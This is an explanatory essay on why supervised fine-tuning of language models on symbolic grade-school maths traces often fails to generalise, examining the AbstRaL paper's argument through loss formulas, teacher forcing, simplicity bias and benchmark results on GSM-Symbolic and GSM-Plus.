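# Why supervised fine-tuning on abstract reasoning traces can fail to transfer

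## The claim and the terms it rests on

Supervised fine-tuning on abstract reasoning traces trains a language model on worked solutions that use symbols in place of specific numbers. The aim is for the model to learn a general method rather than the answer to one problem. For example, if Li is 12 and Jung is 2 years older, the model should learn to add the age difference to the younger person's age, which works for any two people, and not just that Jung is 14.

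*AbstRaL* (Gao, Bosselut, Bengio and Abbe, 2025) reports that the method often falls short of this purpose. According to the paper, such training teaches a decent abstract format, but its objective also "forces LLMs [large language models] to learn the specific contexts of each training sample", which hinders them from learning a more general strategy. The model learns what an abstract solution looks like, along with many details of the training stories, and it often writes the wrong formula when given a new story.

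The claim is that the method "often" fails, not that it always does, and it does not extend to reasoning in general. For the version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2026) reworded the abstract so that the same finding now opens with "Focusing on GSM", meaning grade-school mathematics.

### Training a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a unit of text, such as a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a symbol. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Pretraining adjusts the weights on a very large and mixed body of text to produce a pretrained model.

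Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains that model further, on a much smaller set of questions with example answers, to reproduce those answers. The usual measure of how well it does this is the next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token of the example answer, based on everything before it, summed over all the answer's tokens. A low loss means that the model gives a high probability to the answer exactly as written. Papers also call this the autoregressive or causal language modelling loss. It is not specific to fine-tuning. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned their models with the same objective used in pretraining.

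In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule gives each answer a reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The model does not have to reproduce any example word for word.

In-context learning can also produce new behaviour, without changing the model's weights. The prompt contains instructions or a few solved examples, and the model continues in the same manner only while they are in the prompt.

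A reasoning trace is a written step-by-step solution. It can be a training target written by a person or another model, or it can be the output of the model under test. An abstract trace uses symbols such as in0 and out0 in place of specific values.

### One problem, written twice

The conference slides by Gao, Bosselut and colleagues use a problem about two ages. It appears here, slightly reworded, beside an abstract version in the notation of their training data.

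| | With numbers | With symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Li is 12 years old, and Jung is 2 years older. How old is Jung? | Li is [in0] years old, and Jung is [in1] years older. How old is Jung? |
| Worked answer | Jung is 12 + 2 = 14 years old. | Li is [in0] years old. Jung is [in1] years older than Li. So Jung is `<<in0+in1=out0>>` years old. The final answer is out0. |
| Without the story | 12 + 2 = 14 | in0 + in1 = out0 |

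The bottom right cell holds the abstraction, which is the chain of symbolic formulas that solves the problem, without the story. This chain has only one formula, but most problems need several. The same abstraction gives the age of Wu, who is 5 years older than 15-year-old Zhou, and of Sam, who is 19 years older than 37-year-old Amy. Surface context is everything that differs between these problems while the formula stays the same: names, objects, wording, and instructions.

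In Gao and colleagues' set-up, a larger model first replaces the numbers in the question with symbols and lists what each symbol stands for. The model under training then writes the abstract answer, which is its only task. A script extracts the formulas between the double angle brackets, and an equation solver puts the numbers back in and computes the result.

An abstraction is faithful if it matches the structure of the problem and so yields the correct answer. Suppose that a model answers the question about Jung with `<<in0-in1=out0>>`. It uses the right brackets and symbols, and its last line names out0 as the final answer, but it gives 10 for Jung, which is wrong. The model has learnt the format, the layout and notation of the training answers, but not the strategy, the procedure that picks the right quantities and operations for a new problem. The claim of Gao and colleagues depends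 on this difference.

The abstract answer in the table also still mentions Li, Jung and years, with only the numbers removed. Gao and colleagues kept the story so that training answers would resemble the step-by-step prose a model has already learned in earlier training. Their full format is wordier than the table shows. It lists the sub-questions first, then takes them one at a time and restates the relevant conditions before each formula, so formulas make up a small share of the text.

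### The test sets

Researchers test whether a model has learnt more than a format by changing the problems and observing the results. A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data on which a model trained and the data on which it runs. In their slides, Gao and colleagues use the term more narrowly for a change from a problem X with solution Y to another problem X′ with solution Y′ that shares its abstraction. A robust model should then satisfy p(Y | X) ≈ p(Y′ | X′), meaning that it should be about as likely to solve the altered problem as the original. Gao and colleagues distinguish instantiation shifts, which alter names, numbers or phrasing, from interferential shifts, which add a condition that fits the topic but does not affect the answer.

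All three problem collections originate with GSM8K, a set of human-written grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2021. It has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, each with a solution in ordinary prose. A problem takes two to eight steps and needs little beyond basic arithmetic, so a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every one. The designers avoided problems that differ only in superficial details. This makes the test set more informative, but it also means that the training set seldom contains two nearly identical stories with the same structure. Gao and colleagues built their abstract traces from the training set and kept the 6,386 whose formulas still gave the right answer after the rewriting.

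GSM8K has been public for years, so a model's pretraining data may include the test problems. This is one reason for using the other two collections.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the test problems into templates with slots for names and numbers. Each template also specifies the values allowed in each slot and the conditions that must hold, for instance that a division leaves no remainder when the answer must be a whole number. The number ranges stay close to those of the original problems because the aim was to test reasoning, not arithmetic. Drawing 50 samples from each template gives 5,000 problems, which form 50 test sets of 100. Gao and colleagues run all 50 sets with new numbers, with new names and with both, and compare the average accuracy in each case with the accuracy on the 100 originals.

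*GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) alters each of the 1,319 test problems in eight ways, giving 10,552 variants. GPT-4 drafted them, and human annotators corrected nearly a fifth. In the paper's running example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, and the question is how much she earns. The abstraction has two steps: in0 − in1 − in2 = out0, then out0 × in3 = out1.

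Gao and colleagues use five of the eight alterations. Three change the numbers, so that 16 eggs become 20, 16 eggs become 1600, or the price goes from 2 to 2.5. One rephrases the question. The last adds a distracting condition, in which Janet uses two eggs for a pet parrot and a neighbour replaces them. Gao and colleagues leave out the alterations that change the abstraction itself, such as having Janet use two more eggs for a hair mask, which adds a subtraction.

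This choice limits what the tests can show. The drop in accuracy from original to altered problems measures how much a model's success depends on surface context when the structure stays fixed. Whether the model can find the right structure for a problem it has never seen is a separate question. Accuracy on the original test problems is just as relevant to that question, provided that those problems did not leak into pretraining.

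The replacement step turns a number into in0 whether it is 12, 15 or 37. If this step works correctly, changing only the numbers in a problem does not change the text that an abstractly trained model receives. New names, rephrasing and distracting conditions do change that text, so they are the harder test of what the model has learnt.

### The argument in six premises

Gao and colleagues put their reasoning into a single paragraph. Spelled out, it comes to six premises.

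1. The next-token loss gives credit for every token of the training answer, including the words that tell the story.
2. Training that lowers this loss therefore makes the model fit the particular contexts of its training samples.
3. Fitting those contexts hinders the model from learning the general strategy.
4. At test time, new contexts then skew the model's answers, and it often produces abstractions that do not match the problem.
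5. Instructions and examples in a prompt are not enough to make a model reason abstractly, so it needs training.
6. An objective that scores the abstraction and not the wording around it repairs the failure.

If the story is part of the training answer, the loss covers its wording by definition (premise 1). It is much less obvious that a model that fits the contexts will miss the strategy (premise 3). The loss also covers the tokens in the formula, so a model's loss is higher if it puts a minus where the training answer has a plus. Nothing in the definition prevents a model from learning both the stories and the strategy. Premise 3 holds only if learning the stories somehow keeps the model from learning the strategy, and only experiments can settle whether it does.

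The remedy calls for similar caution. Gao and colleagues apply RL after SFT, with a reward based only on the extracted formulas. If this works, it would fit their diagnosis, but also other explanations. For example, the model may simply have needed more training, or it may gain from practising on its own answers regardless of what the reward leaves out. So premise 6 could be true even if premises 2 and 3 are false.

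The premise about prompting rests on earlier work with the same first author. In *Efficient Tool Use with Chain-of-Abstraction Reasoning*, Gao, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2024) trained models to write solutions with placeholders for intermediate results, such as [20 + 35 = y1] followed by [90 − y1 = y2], and left the calculation to a tool. They used plain SFT and said that planning with abstract chains lets models learn more general reasoning strategies. The later paper, a year and a half afterwards, claims that SFT hinders the learning of general strategies. Both claims can be true if abstract traces teach more than ordinary ones but less than RL can add. They are still in tension, because the later paper can blame the training objective only if SFT hinders general strategies, rather than merely teaching them less well than RL.

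*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) rejects that reading outright. It argues that generalisation depends on the length of training, the quality and structure of the data, and the model's initial capability, and is not an inherent property of the SFT objective. If that is right, premises 2 to 4 may hold for some training runs but not for SFT in general. The same doubt applies to the popular slogan that SFT memorises and RL generalises, of which the claim about abstract traces is a special case.

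Because of this dependence on capability, the evidence has to be interpreted with care. Most of it comes from open-weight models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters, all far weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. Gao and colleagues used models ranging from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Llama-3.1-8B, and they say that weak robustness is mainly a problem of smaller models. It takes a separate argument to extend a failure in a model with half a billion parameters to a much stronger one.

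## What the next-token loss rewards in an abstract trace

Premise 1, that the loss gives credit for every token of the training answer, follows directly from the formula. Let x be the question, with symbols already in place of its numbers, and let y₁, y₂, … yₙ be the tokens of the training answer. The loss on that answer is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and p(yₜ | …) is the probability the model gives to token number t, given the question and all the earlier answer tokens. Σₜ sums the terms over positions 1 to n. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, a token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 nats, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The sum treats every token the same way, whether it is a plus sign or a name.

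Gao and colleagues compute the loss only on the tokens of the abstract answer, not on the question. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) explain in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* that this is the usual practice in SFT, where the prompt is a fixed prefix and training optimises only the response. So the model isn't rewarded for predicting that a problem will be about Li and Jung, and the story's words count towards the loss only where the answer repeats them.

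### How a single token changes the model

Before it has probabilities, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities: pᵥ = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ), where zᵥ is the logit of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If ℓₜ is the loss at position t, its gradient on the logits is

∂ℓₜ/∂zᵥ = pᵥ − 1[v = yₜ]

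The last term is the one-hot target, which is 1 for the token in the training answer and 0 for every other token. The gradient is therefore the predicted probabilities minus this target. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which raises the logit of the training token and lowers the others.

Suppose that the next token in the age problem should be a plus sign, and that the model gives 0.6 to plus, 0.3 to minus and 0.1 to times. The gradient is −0.4 for plus, +0.3 for minus and +0.1 for times. At another position, the training answer has "So", and the model gives 0.5 to "So", 0.3 to "Therefore" and 0.2 to "Thus". The gradient on "Therefore" is also +0.3, so the loss pushes it down as hard as the minus sign, even though only the minus sign would have made the answer wrong. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *ProFit* that SFT penalises valid paraphrases along with errors, which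 they say leads to overfitting to the surface form of the one reference answer.

### Teacher forcing

The formula also implies teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the *correct* earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself. When the model learns to predict the plus sign in the age problem, the training answer has already supplied the sentence "Jung is [in1] years older than Li". At test time, the model continues from its own text. If it has just written that Li is older than Jung, the most natural continuation is a minus sign, and the resulting formula is wrong even though each step follows from the last.

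*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) distinguishes two criticisms that people often conflate. The familiar one is that errors compound during generation. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each token, its chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 87%. This criticism assumes that training has produced a good next-token predictor. The paper's own criticism, which matters more for premise 3, is that teacher forcing can prevent a model from becoming one.

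### A worked example

In this invented example, a short abstract trace has 19 tokens. Twelve are wording, such as names and connectives, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. Five are notation, such as angle brackets, with a probability of 0.95 each. Two are decisions, one about which operation to use and one about which quantity, with a probability of 0.6 each. The table shows the loss before training and after two imaginary training runs. Run A improves only the predictions of decision tokens, and run B improves only those of wording tokens.

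| | Before training | After run A | After run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 wording tokens | 0.5 each: 8.3 nats | 0.5 each: 8.3 nats | 0.9 each: 1.3 nats |
| 5 notation tokens | 0.95 each: 0.26 nats | 0.95 each: 0.26 nats | 0.95 each: 0.26 nats |
| 2 decision tokens | 0.6 each: 1.0 nats | 0.99 each: 0.02 nats | 0.6 each: 1.0 nats |
| Total loss | 9.6 nats | 8.6 nats | 2.5 nats |
| Decisions' share of the loss | 11% | 0.2% | 40% |
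| Chance that both decisions are right | 36% | 98% | 36% |

A group of tokens' share of the loss measures how uncertain the model still is about them, not how much it has learned about them. Before training, the decisions carry about a tenth of the loss. In run A, the model learns to solve the problem, and the loss falls by only a tenth. In run B, the loss falls by nearly three quarters, but the model learns nothing about the problem. After training, the decisions' share of the loss is far larger in run B than in run A.

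In Run B, the model learns the wording but not the strategy, which is the outcome Gao and colleagues describe. The loss alone does not make that outcome likely. The push on each decision token is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, compared with 0.5 on each wording token, so the decisions still get a substantial correction, and the twelve other tokens do not reduce it. However, all the tokens share the same weights, so a change that improves the wording may make the decisions worse in new stories.

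To strengthen the case, Liu and colleagues prove that the size of a token's gradient on the weights is at least γ(1 − p), where p is the token's probability and γ is a positive number that reflects how strongly the logits respond to the weights. This doesn't establish their conclusion that less probable tokens inevitably produce larger gradients, which can outweigh those of the important tokens. The theorem only gives each token a minimum, and a token with a lower minimum can still have the larger gradient. Larger gradients also don't necessarily outweigh the others, since gradients from different stories can point in different directions and partly cancel out.

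### Which tokens carry the decisions in real traces

Since 2025, several groups have measured how probability and loss are distributed across the tokens of real traces. Those traces used ordinary numbers, so the results apply only partly to abstract traces.

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*. They let a model solve problems from the GSM8K training set and kept its correct solutions. At each position, they replaced the token with the model's second choice and let the model finish the solution, then repeated this with its third choice. If both replacements led to a wrong answer, they counted the original token as critical. Across five models, only 6.7% to 11.6% of tokens were critical. For Qwen2.5-7B, that is about 17 tokens in an average solution of 222.

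Numbers made up over 80% of the critical tokens for Qwen2.5-7B and over half for Llama-3.1-8B, where words made up another quarter. A number in an ordinary solution can show which quantity goes into a step or give the result of the arithmetic. In an abstract trace, the choice between in0 and in1 shows which quantity to use, and the equation solver does the arithmetic, so the share of critical tokens may well be different.

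The critical tokens had about the same average probability as the other tokens, at 0.905 and 0.904 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.525 and 0.532 for Llama-3.1-8B. But each model had generated these solutions itself, using the most likely token at each step. When SFT uses traces by a person or another model, the text contains tokens that the model being trained would not have generated.

Liu and colleagues looked at reference answers instead. They had Gemini 3 Pro label each token as core, if it carried the essential reasoning, or trivial, if another expression would do as well, and then computed the probability that Qwen3-4B-Base gave each one. Core tokens were concentrated at high probabilities, while trivial ones dominated the low range. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) reports a similar split among frequent tokens. Operators, brackets and variable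 names had the highest average probability, and generic words such as "particular" and "location" had the lowest. By these measurements, the invented example sets the probabilities of the decisions too low, since a model often gives its operators a probability above 0.6.

The pattern looks almost reversed for longer and harder traces. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained models on solutions to about 500,000 difficult mathematics problems. In solutions written by the model DeepSeek-R1, about 55% of the tokens had a loss below 0.1 nats (a probability above 0.9) before training, and about 75% did afterwards. Most of the remaining learning signal therefore came from a minority of tokens. The most frequent of these high-loss tokens were words such as "Perhaps", "Another" and "Now", which mark a turn in the argument. Li and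 colleagues call them key reasoning tokens. Liu and colleagues would probably have counted many of them as replaceable.

The word "perhaps" may introduce a new approach in one place and be a habit of style in another. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) calls the minority of tokens at which a model is very uncertain "forking tokens", because the reasoning can branch there. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most planning tokens were uncertain, but fewer than 10% of the uncertain tokens had a planning function. The rest varied the phrasing or the calculation without changing the approach. So high loss doesn't reliably show where the decisions are, even in traces where the decisions do have a high loss.

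*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) finds that self-talk phrases in a model's reasoning have persistently lower probabilities than the average token. It infers that these phrases disproportionately influence training although they carry little information.

Li and colleagues also provide a real case in which models that reached a lower total loss did worse on new problems. They trained the same models on solutions to the same problems from two sources, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and kept only solutions with correct final answers. The loss fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 nats per token on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions, but levelled off at around 0.6 on the gpt-oss-120b solutions. Llama-3.1-8B nevertheless averaged only 29.5% on five mathematics benchmarks after training on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions, compared with 50.5% after training on the gpt-oss-120b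 solutions. They tried longer training on two of the models, and it did not close the gap in either.

The loss was lower partly because the DeepSeek-R1 solutions contained more routine tokens, such as those in simple sums, which pulled the average down. The words that mark turns had similar losses in both sets after training, about 1.5 and 1.8 nats. An abstract trace with much repeated phrasing could have a low average loss for the same reason, so a falling training loss is not evidence that a model has learned the strategy.

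A more informative way to divide up a trace is by what a model can learn about each token without the right question. *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) does this by pairing questions with answers to other questions and fine-tuning a model on the mismatched pairs. If a token's loss falls, the method classes the token as boilerplate, since the model could learn it without a useful question. Otherwise it counts as a reasoning token. In the age problem, "The final answer is" and the angle brackets would be boilerplate. The choice between in0 + in1 and in0 − in1 would not, except that a model could learn which operation is more common overall. The method separates format from the rest quite well, but it does not separate a good reason for choosing the plus sign from a bad one, because both depend on the question.

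### Two meanings of "learning the context"

Gao and colleagues say that SFT makes a model learn the specific contexts of its training samples. This could mean that the model learns to reproduce story words in its answers, or that it learns to associate those words with an operation. Only the second produces wrong formulas.

A model can predict the names in an abstract answer by copying them from the question, which works just as well for Wu and Zhou as for Li and Jung. Other words, such as "So" or "Therefore", may not be in the question. The choice between those two is arbitrary, so a model can be sure of it only if it has memorised the training answer. This memorisation need not affect the formula.

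When Gao and colleagues trained models to write only the formulas, accuracy fell sharply, which suggests that story words in the answer are not the main obstacle. The words could still cause some of the difficulty, since this training also removed the intermediate steps in which a model can work out the problem, but the result does show that they are useful.

Tying an operation to story words is more serious. Suppose that in every training problem with the phrase "older than", the correct operation happens to be addition. At least two rules then fit the data:

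- If the question contains "older than", add.
- Work out which person is older. Add if the question asks for that person's age, and subtract if it asks for the other's.

Both rules put the plus sign in the right place in every training answer, so they have the same loss on it. In a new problem, Wu is [in0] years old and [in1] years older than Zhou, and the question is how old Zhou is. The correct abstraction is in0 − in1 = out0. A model that has learned the first rule writes in0 + in1 = out0, which is correctly formatted but unfaithful to the problem. If Wu is 20 and the difference is 5, the model's equation makes Zhou 25 instead of 15.

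This can happen even though the loss covers only the answer, because the model reads the question before it predicts the plus sign, and any word in the question can become a cue. It could happen even if the training answer were a bare formula with no story words. So the failure that Gao and colleagues want to explain can occur without the credit that the loss gives to the wording, the starting point of their argument.

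### What the loss would teach with unlimited data

The main objection to the argument is that the next-token loss is lowest for a model that has learned the truth. Let q be the true distribution of answers to a question, meaning the probability with which each possible answer would appear in an endless supply of training data. The average loss of a model with distribution p is the cross-entropy between the two, which splits into two parts:

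E_q[−log p(y | x)] = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The left side is the loss averaged over answers drawn from q. H(q) is the entropy of q, which measures how unpredictable the answers are. No model can reduce it. KL(q ‖ p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from p differing from q. It is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when p equals q.

For an abstract trace, the next-token loss rewards matching how often each token comes next, rather than memorising one answer. If half of all answers use "So" at a given point and half use "Therefore", the best model gives each a probability of 0.5 and has an average loss of 0.69 nats. A model that has memorised one answer and gives 0.99 to "So" and 0.01 to "Therefore" has an average loss of about 2.3 nats. At the operator, the question normally determines the correct operation, so the best model gives that operation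 a probability close to 1. If some "older than" problems in the supply need subtraction, the best model subtracts in those, while a rule that always adds would have a high loss on them.

Suppose 5% of the problems with "older than" need subtraction. A model that relies on the phrase alone does best by giving plus a probability of 0.95 and minus 0.05, which leaves an average loss of about 0.2 nats at the operator. A model that works out who is older can reduce this loss to zero. So the loss rewards the strategy as long as the data contain problems where the shortcut fails.

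Real training sets are finite, and Gao and colleagues' training set has only one answer to each question. The target at every position is therefore one-hot, and the loss reaches zero only if the model gives every word of every answer a probability of 1, including words that someone else might have written differently. Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that, on small fine-tuning sets in general, the loss encourages a model to concentrate on the few responses in the data and neglect other plausible ones. Premise 2 is therefore right about wording, provided that training continues long enough to push the loss that low.

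The training data may also contain no counterexample to a shortcut for making the decisions, in which case the loss rewards the shortcut as much as the strategy. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a card game in which jack, queen and king always counted as 10 during training. The rules "a king is 10" and "look up the value of a king in the instructions" fitted the data equally well. When the instructions assigned a new value, most of the fine-tuned models stopped following them. Varying the values in the training data largely removed the problem, without any change to the loss function.

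Unlimited data would not help either if none of it contained such counterexamples. The minimum at q guarantees good answers only to the kinds of question that the data contains. For premise 3 to hold, then, several rules must fit the training data, and training must tend to select a bad one.

### Which rule training finds

Neural networks tend to learn simple rules over complex ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this with synthetic and image data in which several features each predicted the right label perfectly. The trained networks relied only on the simplest feature. In one experiment, the data had one simple feature and 249 complex ones. The network performed just as well when all the complex features were scrambled, but no better than chance when the simple one was. The networks were able to learn the complex features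 and had enough data to do so.

*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves that simplicity bias arises in two-layer networks trained from small initial weights by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. During training, the most important neurons align with several directions, and the number of directions does not grow with the network's width. Earlier proofs needed stricter assumptions about the data. Language models are much more complex than two-layer networks, so the result may not apply to them.

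In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) explain when a network should give up a simple shortcut for a more complex rule. They treat learning as compression, where the goal is to minimize the combined length of a description of the rule and a description of the data given that rule. A more complex rule is better only if it shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the rule. In the age example, the strategy saves about 0.2 nats for every "older than" problem. If its description were 100 nats longer than the shortcut's, an invented figure, it would take about 500 such problems to make up the difference. With no counterexamples, the strategy would save nothing, however much data there was. On a partly synthetic benchmark, the networks moved between features in the order that the theory predicts. Marty and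 colleagues also identify conditions in which *less* data is better, because it keeps a network from learning complex cues that are unreliable.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing can mislead a model even with unlimited data. Their example is a star-shaped graph, with several arms running out from a centre. The model gets the centre, a goal at the end of one arm, and a shuffled list of the graph's connections, and it has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. Only the first step is difficult, because it requires choosing the right arm. After that, each point on the path has just one neighbour further out, which the model can look up in the list.

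In training, teacher forcing gives the model the correct first step whenever it predicts a later one. The model soon learns to look up the next neighbour, and nearly all the tokens in the answer then provide no further training signal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Only the first step can still train the model to plan, and its signal is very weak because an almost correct method of finding the arm does no better than a guess.

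Small Transformers, the pretrained model GPT-2 Large, and models with the Mamba architecture were trained on up to 200,000 graphs and fitted them perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they chose an arm at random, so with five arms they were right about a fifth of the time. Accuracy rose steeply when the models had to write the path backwards from the goal, which requires no planning. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also describes the failure as the model memorising the first step for the training graphs and guessing it for new ones.

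This is consistent with the argument from the true distribution. A model that always chose the right arm would have a lower loss on new graphs, but training does not reach it. The result matters for the claim about abstract traces because it shows that easy tokens in an answer *can* keep a model from learning the hard one, which is the nearest thing to a mechanism for premise 3.

Researchers disagree about how far the mechanism extends. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, reproduced the failure with small models trained from scratch, then made minor changes to the task and the data. One change hid or replaced some of the correct earlier tokens during training, so that the model could not always rely on looking up the next neighbour. Another listed the connections of each arm in order, though still mixed with those of other arms. With either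 change, models learned the task with teacher forcing and next-token prediction on small graphs, but were less successful as the graphs grew. Frydenlund calls the broader claim against next-token prediction "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) argues that on less extreme tasks such cheats increase the amount of data needed for learning but don't necessarily prevent it.

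Abstract traces in the format of Gao and colleagues somewhat resemble the star graph. They begin with a list of sub-questions, and writing a good list requires a plan for the whole solution. In training, the model predicts each formula with the correct list already in its context. Much of what it learns from the formulas may therefore be how to turn a finished plan into symbols, while few tokens teach it to make the plan. This is a conjecture, and the effect would be limited on grade-school problems, since most need only a few steps and the question often states the quantities in the order they are used.

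Pretraining is another difference. The points on a star graph are arbitrary labels, so GPT-2 Large's pretraining could not help it, and the experiments on simplicity bias mostly concern networks that start with no knowledge. A language model fine-tuned on age problems has already read many sentences about who is older than whom. If it can already tell when to add and when to subtract, it has little more to learn before it can use the strategy, and the shortcut may not be the simpler rule.

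## Learning the format and learning the strategy

The final number alone does not show whether a fine-tuned model has learned a strategy, because different errors can make that number wrong. The model may break the notation, so that a script cannot parse its formulas. It may write parseable formulas with the wrong quantities or operations. If it works with ordinary numbers, it may also choose the right quantities and operations but make an arithmetic mistake. The claim that fine-tuning teaches the format but not the strategy is about parseable but wrong formulas, so a test of the claim has to distinguish them from the other errors.

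### Telling the two apart

An abstract answer can pass or fail three checks. The examples below are faulty answers to the question about Jung, where in0 is Li's age and in1 is the difference.

| Check | What it requires | An answer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | The formulas stand between double angle brackets, and the last line names the symbol with the final answer. | Jung is in0+in1 years old. |
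| Solvable | Every symbol comes from the question or from another formula in the answer. | `<<in0+in2=out0>>` |
| Faithful | The formulas use the right quantities and operations. | `<<in0-in1=out0>>` |

A model has learned the format if its answers to new problems are readable and solvable, and the strategy if they are also faithful. A model that combined the available symbols at random could still format every answer perfectly. A model that correctly chose addition but omitted the brackets would score zero, because the script would find no formula. Showing that a model has learned the format without the strategy therefore requires two rates, the share of its answers that are solvable and the share of those solvable answers that are faithful.

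Researchers usually judge faithfulness by the final number, which is a slightly lenient test. If Li is 2 and Jung is 2 years older, `<<in0*in1=out0>>` gives Jung's correct age of 4, even though it multiplies instead of adding. Testing the formula with other values would expose the mistake. Comparing the formulas with a reference solution is too strict, since a correct answer may have its steps in another order or include an unused calculation.

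### From the question to the number

In one example, Gao and colleagues show how the four steps of their method, AbstRaL, lead from a question to a number. In this test problem, Jaime has 64 eggs and 2 trays that hold 24 eggs each, and the question is how many eggs will not fit.

1. **Recognising the conditions.** The larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, records that in0 = 24, in1 = 64 and in2 = 2. Its instructions also tell it to bring hidden numbers into the open, so that "twice" becomes "2 times" before the replacement.
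2. **Abstract reasoning.** The model under training writes an abstract answer with the formulas in0 × in2 = out0 and in1 − out0 = out1.
3. **Extracting the formulas.** A pattern-matching script takes these two formulas out of the answer.
4. **Solving them.** SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, treats the formulas and the recorded replacements as one system of equations. It finds that out0 is 48 and out1 is 16.

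In a variant of the problem, Arash has 302 crackers and 7 trays that hold 39 each. The same two formulas give 273 and 29. Gao and colleagues also gave this variant, with its ordinary numbers, to Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct after eight worked examples in the prompt. The model chose the right operations but worked out 7 × 39 as 280, and answered 22. A model that leaves the arithmetic to SymPy cannot make that mistake, which matters when comparing abstract training with ordinary prompting.

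The outside tools contribute little to AbstRaL's final scores. Gao and colleagues tested this by having the trained models carry out all four steps themselves, with a separate prompt for each. On problems with new names and numbers, accuracy fell from 44.6% to 43.6% for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and from 90.2% to 90.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

### The training traces

The traces that teach the abstract reasoning step use a format called GranulAR (granularly-decomposed abstract reasoning). Gao and colleagues made them from the "Socratic" version of GSM8K, in which a sub-question comes before each step of the solution. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rewrote each solution twice, first replacing the numbers with symbols, then moving the sub-questions to the front and adding the relevant conditions before each formula.

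In one example from the rewriting prompt, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the problem is to find how many she sold altogether. The trace opens with two sub-questions, one about the May sales and one about the total. The first is then repeated, followed by a statement that Natalia sold [in0] clips in April and [in1] as many in May, and the formula `<<in0*in1=out0>>`. The second follows the same pattern and ends with `<<in0+out0=out1>>`. The last sentence gives out1 as the final answer. The whole trace uses about 110 words to present two short formulas.

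Much of that wording is easy to predict without memorising anything about Natalia. Each sub-question appears twice, the conditions closely follow the question, and the linking sentences, such as "Let's answer each sub-question one by one", are the same in every trace. The model mainly has to work out the list of sub-questions, which conditions to restate, and the formulas.

SymPy checked the formulas after each rewriting. The first check left 6,503 of the 7,473 problems, and the second left the 6,386 used in training. The checks tested only the final number, so a trace with a clumsy list of sub-questions could pass. They also removed about one problem in seven, and problems that are hard to rewrite in symbols were probably more likely to be removed. The training data may therefore have included fewer problems with unusual structures than the full GSM8K training set.

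### Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning

The full method follows SFT with a much longer stage of RL. The most direct evidence for the claim comes from leaving out the RL stage, and Gao and colleagues report results for two models trained this way. The table compares these results with those of the full method and of ordinary prompting, in which the model sees eight worked examples with numbers, has no further training and does its own arithmetic. All figures are percentages of problems solved.

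| | 0.5B: prompting | 0.5B: SFT only | 0.5B: full method | 7B: prompting | 7B: SFT only | 7B: full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM-Symbolic** | | | | | | |
| Original 100 problems | 38.0 | 36.0 | 44.0 | 95.0 | 82.0 | 91.0 |
| New names and numbers | 34.0 | 29.6 | 44.6 | 87.7 | 78.5 | 90.2 |
| **GSM-Plus** | | | | | | |
| Original 1,319 problems | 42.4 | 35.7 | 46.7 | 91.8 | 82.3 | 89.2 |
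| Numbers changed | 34.8 | 38.0 | 46.7 | 84.1 | 82.1 | 89.1 |
| Question rephrased | 43.6 | 32.3 | 46.3 | 90.5 | 80.0 | 89.9 |
| Distractor added | 22.7 | 28.3 | 36.5 | 76.3 | 74.5 | 82.3 |

SFT alone does much worse than the full method in every row, so Gao and colleagues are right that it falls short. They attribute this to new contexts in the test data skewing the model's answers, but that doesn't explain why the SFT-only models also do much worse on unaltered problems.

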